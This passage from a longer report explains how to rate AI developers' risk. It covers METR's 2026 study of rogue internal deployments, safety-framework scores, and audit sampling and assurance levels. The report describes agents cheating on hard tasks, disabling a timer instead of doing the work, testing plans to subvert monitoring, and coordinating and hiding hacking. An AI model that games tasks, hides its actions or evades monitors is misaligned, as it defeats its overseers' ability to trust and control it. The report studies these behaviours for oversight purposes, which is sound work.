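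A rater with access to a company could ask for better evidence of pressure, such as how many days passed between the last safety test and the release, and how often a safety concern has delayed a launch. Even then, the pressure score should carry little weight, because a rater who has already scored faster development and wider access for agents would be counting the effects of pressure twice.

### Combining the scores

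Multiplying the scores is closer to the way safety failures happen than averaging them, which can be badly wrong. Maheshwari and colleagues argue that harm from internal use requires three risk factors at once, together with at least one of two sources of threat. If one factor is close to zero, the risk is low even if the others are high. Take a highly capable model (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) with wide access (0.9) that hardly ever misbehaves (0.1). The average is 0.63, which overstates the risk, while the product is 0.08. However, the product depends heavily on the accuracy of the lowest score. If the true tendency to misbehave were 0.3, the product would triple.

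### METR's assessment of four companies

The most thorough attempt to measure these things inside companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models as of the assessment window, February 16 to March 16, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out while working on a problem). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

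METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how well it would survive attempts to find it and shut it down. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which was given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in four runs.

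A more direct test used 32 plans for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective and half ineffective. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. That is reassuring, but the test was small. Random guessing would get between 11 and 21 right about 19 times in 20, so a model with some real skill could score in the same range.

On motive, METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, an agent asked to speed up a program disabled the timer instead. The Decoder reports 44 documented incidents, which METR drew from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests.

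Cheating could lead to a rogue deployment because agents usually work under a limit on computing power, and more of it would help them finish a task, or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This finding is more credible because METR drew most of its evidence from agents trying to complete a task and placed little weight on standard tests of models' tendencies or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

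On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had weaknesses. Much of the detail came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately, so the evidence is much deeper for Anthropic than for the other three companies. The lack of similar findings at those three does not show that their monitoring is better. METR thought that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, partly because the models needed to reason on hard tasks in plain language, which a monitor can read.

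METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The reason for the second half of that conclusion is that a rogue agent would have to complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake. Suppose that there are 50 steps and that any single mistake exposes the agent. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 0.95^50 of attempts, or about 8%. At 99%, it succeeds in about 61%. A modest gain in reliability would therefore remove much of the protection. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR as expecting robustness to increase substantially within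 months if alignment, security and monitoring were not strengthened.

### What the companies could keep out

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and then made only minor changes, for accuracy or to add information. But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

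Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave without the public finding out, so outsiders cannot tell whether another company joined and withdrew. If the companies with the most to hide were the most likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it is.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

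For rating purposes, the biggest limit is that METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The report supports only a single verdict on all four developers, so an insurer could not use it to charge one of them more than another. METR had planned from the start to assess each company separately and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry, as its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) proposed.

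Outside assessors' terms of access have since changed, though unevenly. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risk. OpenAI was more restrictive about the Hugging Face attack, limiting METR's investigation to one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Anyone who publishes a score should also publish the terms of the assessor's access.

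### Where means, motive and opportunity fit in the formula

Means and motive roughly correspond to inherent risk, and opportunity to control risk, but each heading also includes something that belongs in the other category.

| METR's heading | Closest term | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Inherent risk | How much skill an agent needs to stay hidden depends on how good the monitoring is |
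| Motive | Inherent risk | Companies have already given the models safety training, which is a control |
| Opportunity | Control risk | The amount of work the company gives to agents, and the access that work requires, are inherent |

Motive is the hardest factor to rate separately from safeguards. The 80% cheating rate was measured in a model that had already been through safety training, so a rater who uses it to score inherent risk must not count that training again when scoring control risk.

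Model capability, or means, can also affect control risk. In METR's 2025 experiments, models that could complete longer tasks were better both at evading monitors and at acting as monitors. More capable models therefore raise inherent risk and may either raise or lower control risk.

METR's conclusion is closest to residual risk because it already accounts for monitoring. But it includes no probability and covers only one kind of failure. In misuse, the motive comes from the customer, so a model that never cheats could still score badly on misuse. A full rating of the developer would need separate assessments of misuse and theft.

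### Why the score goes stale

METR finished collecting evidence in mid-March and published in May. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 9, less than four months after evidence collection ended. By then, agents at OpenAI were coordinating their hacking and trying to keep it secret, the kinds of skill METR had found weakest in the winter.

Faster publication alone would not solve the problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. By that date, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

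How long an inherent risk score stays current depends on how much capability growth the rater accepts before scoring again. If capability, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, doubles every d months and the rater accepts growth by a factor of k, the score lasts d × log₂(k) months. With a doubling time of three months, a rater who accepts one doubling has to reassess every three months, and a yearly rating would allow a sixteenfold increase. Even with a doubling time of eight months, task length would nearly triple between yearly ratings.

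Safety assessments usually happen when a new model is released, which is a poor fit for these risks. Some models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, may never be released. The danger can also grow without a new model, for example when a company gives its existing agents more work and more access. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that testing a model leaves out opportunity, which depends on the company's own systems.

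Maheshwari and colleagues, who examined the laws in California, New York and the European Union on this question, conclude that all three require developers to manage and report risks from internal use of their models, although 80,000 Hours claims that the laws cover models only once they are on sale. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

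That trigger would catch a new model sooner than a fixed schedule, but the developer decides what counts as "substantially". A fixed schedule leaves less to the developer's discretion and also catches gradual changes in access. METR favours periodic assessment of the whole company, and in May it tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. It is probably best to use both, with a full assessment at fixed intervals and a shorter one for each major internal deployment.

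One advantage of assessment at release is that an assessor's objection can delay a launch the company wants. A periodic rating arrives when nobody is waiting to make a decision, so a bad score could go unread. A board could fix this by making the next large training run, or any expansion of what agents may do, depend on a current rating.

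## How do outsiders score a developer's safeguards?

A developer with a high inherent risk can still be fairly safe if its safeguards work, so a rater must next judge control risk, the chance that those safeguards will fail. Outsiders can seldom test a company's security or monitoring, and the main public schemes instead grade what developers publish. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores developers' safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that has long campaigned for action against catastrophic risks from AI, grades whole companies on a wider range of evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

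### Scoring the written policy

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method. It covers 12 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and did so. It assesses each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers the dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and which test results would trigger action. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

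Each framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework does not address the criterion, 50% means it describes a partial approach with important gaps, and 100% means it leaves nothing to improve. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute a particular score.

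In a July score sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which uses SaferAI's criteria, each judgement has little effect on the total. Risk identification is a quarter of the total score. One subgroup makes up 40% of risk identification, and coverage of the risks known from research makes up half of that subgroup, so this criterion counts for 5% of the total (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). A company that raised its score on this criterion from 50% to 75% would gain 1.25 percentage points overall.

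The latest results are:

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
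| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The median score is 18%. The bottom row shows an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. It would score 51%, so about half of the available marks are for things no company has fully promised.

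The gap between the median score and best practice is much wider in governance (20% against 75%) than in risk analysis (17% against 28%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy good governance from banks and nuclear operators but have mostly chosen not to, whereas good ways of measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a low governance score reflects worse on a company than a low risk analysis score.

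No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. The median score for safeguards against loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction, was 6%.

Two entries in the table call for caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses this, but a framework written with the scorers' help is likely to address their criteria, whatever the company does in practice. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five newer versions by July 2026.

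According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. For instance, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework and removed a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards.

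### Grading the whole company

The AI Safety Index appears about twice a year. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and sorts 37 indicators into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that a company runs on its current models, and those it lets outsiders run.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) uses SaferAI's four groups of criteria.
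- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

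Seven outside experts then read the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, David Krueger, who studies AI safety in Montreal, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The experts graded each company by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

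| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
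| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic scored highest because reviewers found its framework the most detailed and saw its testing for deception and automated AI research as solid. It was also the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a description of how the models should behave. Reviewers gave OpenAI high marks for the breadth of its testing. But its leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and the company disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Google DeepMind lost marks because it was unclear who inside the company could halt a release.

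Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a fuller framework. Its whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but reviewers faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed for somewhat different reasons. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale, and saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework and did badly on safety benchmarks. Mistral's leaders also play down the risks of advanced AI.

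The reviewers' harshest comments also applied to the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. No company ran a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do harm, on the flagship model under review. Hardly any had a truly independent review of their safety tests.

### How firm the grades are

Small differences in the index can change a company's letter grade. The institute rounds down, so a company needs 2.3 for a C+, and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after missing that cutoff by 0.02 points. If all seven experts graded one domain and one of them had given OpenAI a full letter grade more, the domain score would have risen by 1/7 and the overall score by 1/42, or 0.024, which is about enough to restore the C+. xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05 points.

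A confidence range would help, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts nearly agreed on OpenAI's C or split between B and D. Trends are uncertain too. The summer edition added a reviewer and two indicators, on incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct did not.

The choice of experts probably affects how harsh the grades are more than the order of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. A panel of optimists might have given Anthropic a B+, but it would be unlikely to rank Mistral above Anthropic on this evidence.

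SaferAI's results partly support the index's ranking. Five companies appear in both schemes, and both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They disagree only on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI scores one point apart. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for one of its six domains. The schemes also assessed different versions of several frameworks.

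A developer's score depends heavily on the benchmark. An early scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, gave Google DeepMind 75% before the company had published a policy on how it would handle more dangerous models. After it published one, SaferAI gave it 20%. The second score was lower because SaferAI measures developers against what it thinks a nuclear operator would have to show, a benchmark it calls aspirational, and not because Google DeepMind had become less careful.

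In 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, proposed a rubric as a common standard for grading safety frameworks. It grades them from A to F on seven criteria, such as robustness. GovAI did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues thought that such broad criteria cover the right qualities but don't specify which practices would satisfy them, and partly for this reason they wrote 65 narrower ones.

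SaferAI has also changed its own scheme. It first rated companies out of 5 using all public documents, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was far from a 4, the score for strong risk management. SaferAI later rated only companies' frameworks, because large companies publish more and the older method could favour them.

### Written policy and actual practice

SaferAI's restriction makes its scores fairer to compare but less informative about control risk. The criteria check whether a framework describes a process, so a company can score well with a process that does not work. For example, a developer earns marks for naming the level of ability at which it will add safeguards, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model.

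Companies also break their promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to share its models' test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. A draft of the framework had included specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds.

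Scores based on written policies can also understate how well a developer behaves in practice. All 12 companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. But METR could publish its 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without needing their approval, although the companies could withhold some information.

The index does better here because it covers conduct as well as promises. Its risk assessment domain includes tests a company has carried out, and its governance domain includes how the company has treated employees who spoke up. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), noted a persistent gap across the industry between published frameworks and practice.

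But the institute still depends mostly on the companies' own accounts. It says it cannot verify them and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company could therefore leave its most valuable model open to theft without losing marks in the index.

Some indicators reward openness more than safety. In the information sharing domain, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Neither action would prevent model theft. Removing the whole domain would lower the score of Anthropic, the leader, to about 2.5, but its grade would still be a C+.

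How reviewers treat missing information matters more. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. All three got an F for governance. A credit rater without access to a borrower's accounts would refuse to give a rating. An F is defensible as a warning to customers, and it pushes companies to disclose more, but as an estimate of risk it doesn't distinguish companies known to be careless from companies nobody knows much about.

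Whether a developer publishes a detailed safety framework is some evidence of how careful it is. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that careful developers are twice as likely as careless ones to publish a detailed framework. A developer that publishes one would then have a 67% chance of being careful, up from 50%. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it probably shrinks as California and the European Union require frameworks from everyone.

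### Do the scores suit open models?

Mistral, a French company, came last. It publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and change them. The company told Axios that the index penalises this approach, under which customers decide how to adapt the models they run and can build in the controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk, and that open models are the check on it because outsiders can examine them.

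The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied in an interview with the news agency AFP, in a story carried by NDTV: "We reached out many, many times." Mistral did not answer the survey, which explains why the reviewers had so little evidence about the company, but not whether their criteria suit open models.

Mistral can reasonably object to some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops customers from removing safety training by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own data). A company that gives away its weights cannot do this. The scheme also has no way to credit the inspection that open weights allow.

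However, Mistral's low grade does not depend on those indicators. If the reviewers had raised its F for current harms to the C- given to Z.ai, which also releases open models, Mistral's overall score would have risen from 0.33 to at most 0.66, and it would still have failed. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, test its models for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Mistral had promised at the time of the Seoul summit to publish a framework.

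Mistral's argument also covers only customers who want controls, such as a hospital that adds its own filters, and not criminals, who can remove filters. For misuse, an open developer's control risk is close to its maximum once the weights are released, because the company can no longer block a user, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. A low control score for misuse is therefore correct, even though Mistral chose to be open for other reasons. A rater should leave theft out of the score, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free.

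How dangerous this makes Mistral depends on what its models can do, which the index does not take into account. The same applies to Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's study with 8%. Suppose one developer has weak models, with an inherent risk of 0.05, and hardly any safeguards, with a control risk of 0.9. Another has an inherent risk of 0.6 and much better safeguards, with a control risk of 0.3. Multiplying the two figures for each developer gives residual risks of 0.045 and 0.18, so the developer with worse safeguards has a quarter of the residual risk. Ranking the companies by residual risk could therefore reverse the order in either ranking.

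### What an average hides

Both schemes average their parts, which hides weak spots. A company with 4.0 in five of the index's six domains and 0 in the sixth would average 3.33, a B+, while a company with 3.0 in every domain would get a B. The first company ranks higher, even though its other five scores would not matter if a disaster came through the domain it failed.

The alternative is to grade each company by its weakest domain. In the summer index, this would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies would fail because they all got an F for existential safety. This rule has a fault too, since it would erase the difference between Meta and Mistral.

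The right scoring rule depends on how failures encounter the safeguards. Suppose two developers have three safeguards each. Developer A's safeguards let through 10%, 10% and 100% of the failures that reach them, while Developer B's let through 40% each. Both average 40%.

| How failures meet the safeguards | Developer A lets through | Developer B lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure meets one safeguard, at random | 40% | 40% |
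| An attacker finds and uses the weakest safeguard | 100% | 40% |
| Each failure has to get past all three | 1% | 6.4% |

The average is correct only in the first row. Thieves and many misusers belong in the second, because they look for the gap. The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April guessed where it was from data leaked by another company, which is easier than attacking a well-defended server. Where safeguards stand in layers, as when a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer all see the same request, the third row applies and A's useless layer does little harm. (The third row also assumes that the layers fail independently.)

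A rater should therefore sort safeguards by the failure they are meant to stop before combining any scores. The index's domains do not allow this, because security against theft has no domain and whistleblower protection bears on every kind of failure. SaferAI's groups are closer, since risk treatment separates security, protection against misuse and protection against loss of control, but the overall percentage mixes them again. For example, xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, although NVIDIA got 14% for risk treatment and xAI got 5%. xAI made up the difference by describing the dangers better.

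### From a score to a control risk

No scheme gives a probability that safeguards will fail. Anthropic's score of 34% and Cohere's 8% are averages of judgements about how fully a document covers 65 topics, so subtracting them from 100% does not give a control risk. The scale also only ranks frameworks. One at 50% is better than one at 25%, but nobody claims that it stops twice as many failures. Letter grades have the same limit, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the index does not certify how safely any model performs in use.

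Calculating a real control risk requires three things that the schemes lack: a specific kind of failure, confirmation that the safeguard exists and covers every place where that failure could arise, and a measured failure rate. For example, if independent testers found that a filter missed 1% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and that monitoring missed half of those, control risk for this route would be 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, as long as the two fail independently.

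Developers give outsiders little evidence of how well their safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a model's refusals may succeed. No company scored above 10% on this measure, and none showed that its safeguards were good enough to meet its own standards. A rating scheme that gave most of its marks for such figures, and for letting outsiders check them, would come much closer to ranking companies by control risk.

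Until then, the scores are most useful for deciding what to ask developers. An assessor with access to OpenAI could start from the index and ask when its leaders last overrode the safety advisory group, and one with access to Google DeepMind could ask who has the power to stop a release. The answers would be more direct evidence of control risk than the grades are.

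## How likely is an assessor to miss a problem?

Detection risk is the chance that an assessor misses a serious problem, which can happen even with good access to the developer. To catch a problem, an assessor has to look in the right place, recognise what is there and report it. Looking in the right place depends mostly on access, time and sample size, while recognising the problem depends on the quality of the tests and the developer's candour. An assessor who is not independent of the developer may also leave a problem out of the report, which is no better for the reader than missing it.

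If an assessor has an 80% chance of looking in the right place, a 70% chance of then recognising the problem and a 90% chance of then reporting it, the chance that readers learn of it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. If perfect tests made recognition certain, that would rise only to 72%.

### How much an assessor has to read

Suppose that a developer's staff make 2,000 safety decisions in a year, such as waiving a test or closing an alert, and that ten of them were bad. An assessor who reads a random 5% of the decisions has a 95% chance of missing any particular bad one. The chance of missing all ten is:

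0.95^10 = 0.60

About 60% of the time, the assessor finds nothing wrong. To bring that down to 5%, the assessor needs to sample a share s of the decisions such that (1 − s)^10 = 0.05. This gives s = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% (520 decisions).

| Share of decisions read | Chance of missing a single bad one | Chance of missing all of ten | Chance of missing all of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
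| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 26% | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Sampling can show whether a company is generally careless, but it is likely to miss a single terrible decision. The misbehaviour behind Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 occurred in only six of 141,006 test runs. An assessor who read a random 5% of those runs would have had a 74% chance of missing all six. Anthropic found them because it reviewed every run. An assessor could use AI to do the same, but one who relied on the developer's own model might miss whatever that model misses.

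Assessors can do much better by choosing which decisions to read. Suppose staff made 200 of the 2,000 decisions over a colleague's objection or just before a launch, and seven of the ten bad ones are among them. If the assessor still reads only 100 decisions but picks them at random from those 200, the chance of missing all seven is 0.5^7, or under 1%.

These figures hold only if the assessor recognises every bad decision in the sample and the developer's list is complete. If the assessor recognises only half of the bad decisions in a 26% sample, the chance of missing all ten rises from 5% to 25%. If the developer left eight of the ten off the list, through poor records or on purpose, a 26% sample would miss the other two 55% of the time, and even reading the whole list would reveal only those two.

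### Judging the whole from a part

An assessor can judge everything in the sample correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

An assessor may examine a developer's best-behaved model and miss problems in its others. A developer has many models at once, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that the company never meant to release, so even a flawless audit of ChatGPT would have missed the problem.

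Even if the assessor tested the right model, its settings may have changed. Switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter can change what users can do with the same model.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

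Finally, a company may have good safeguards on its product but protect its secrets poorly. A thief who copies the weights from a research server can run the model without the filters that apply to customers. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading developers have already had research secrets stolen.

Testing the same part more thoroughly does not fix these errors. If 30% of a developer's risk comes from its main product, an assessor who examines only that product will miss 70% of the risk even with perfect tests. This mistake is tempting because a public product is easier to examine than a research group's habits. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Examining hardware is useful because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that cannot account for all the computing power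 it uses may have a training run that the assessor does not know about.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the previous one. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect | Rough cost |
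|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of models' inner workings, test logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; staff ignoring policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
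| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and the authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

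The lower two levels can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch deception. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) acknowledged that METR's practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

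The detection risk at a given level therefore depends on the kind of failure. The same AAL-1 audit might have a fairly low detection risk for a public model that gives out instructions for a weapon, and a detection risk close to 1 for a secret training run. Financial auditors must set control risk at its maximum for controls they have not tested. Raters could similarly set detection risk at 1 for every kind of failure that the audit could not have detected. The audit would then leave the developer's residual risk from those failures unchanged.

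Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now, but guess that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

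Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to much of what auditors do at AAL-2, such as checking whether staff followed the release procedure, because that work does not depend on unsettled science.

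### Has anyone reached the second level?

No developer appears to have had an audit labelled AAL-2, although Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could be ready to do one by mid-2026. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered a developer's overall governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. Since then, two projects have each supplied part of what AAL-2 requires.

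One is a pilot by AVERI, the nonprofit institute that Brundage founded to promote such audits, which published its results in August 2026. The pilot tested a way to avoid either showing the developer the test questions, which lets it prepare for them, or giving the assessor the model's weights, which the developer then risks losing. Google DeepMind (2026) describes running the tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. They could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

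The pilot removes one excuse for refusing access and makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. But it covered only one small model. An assessor cannot learn who at the company can access the weights by testing one model in an isolated environment, so this kind of test is closer to AAL-1 in scope.

The other project, in which Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-like access in October, comes closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic is also planning two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can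 publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

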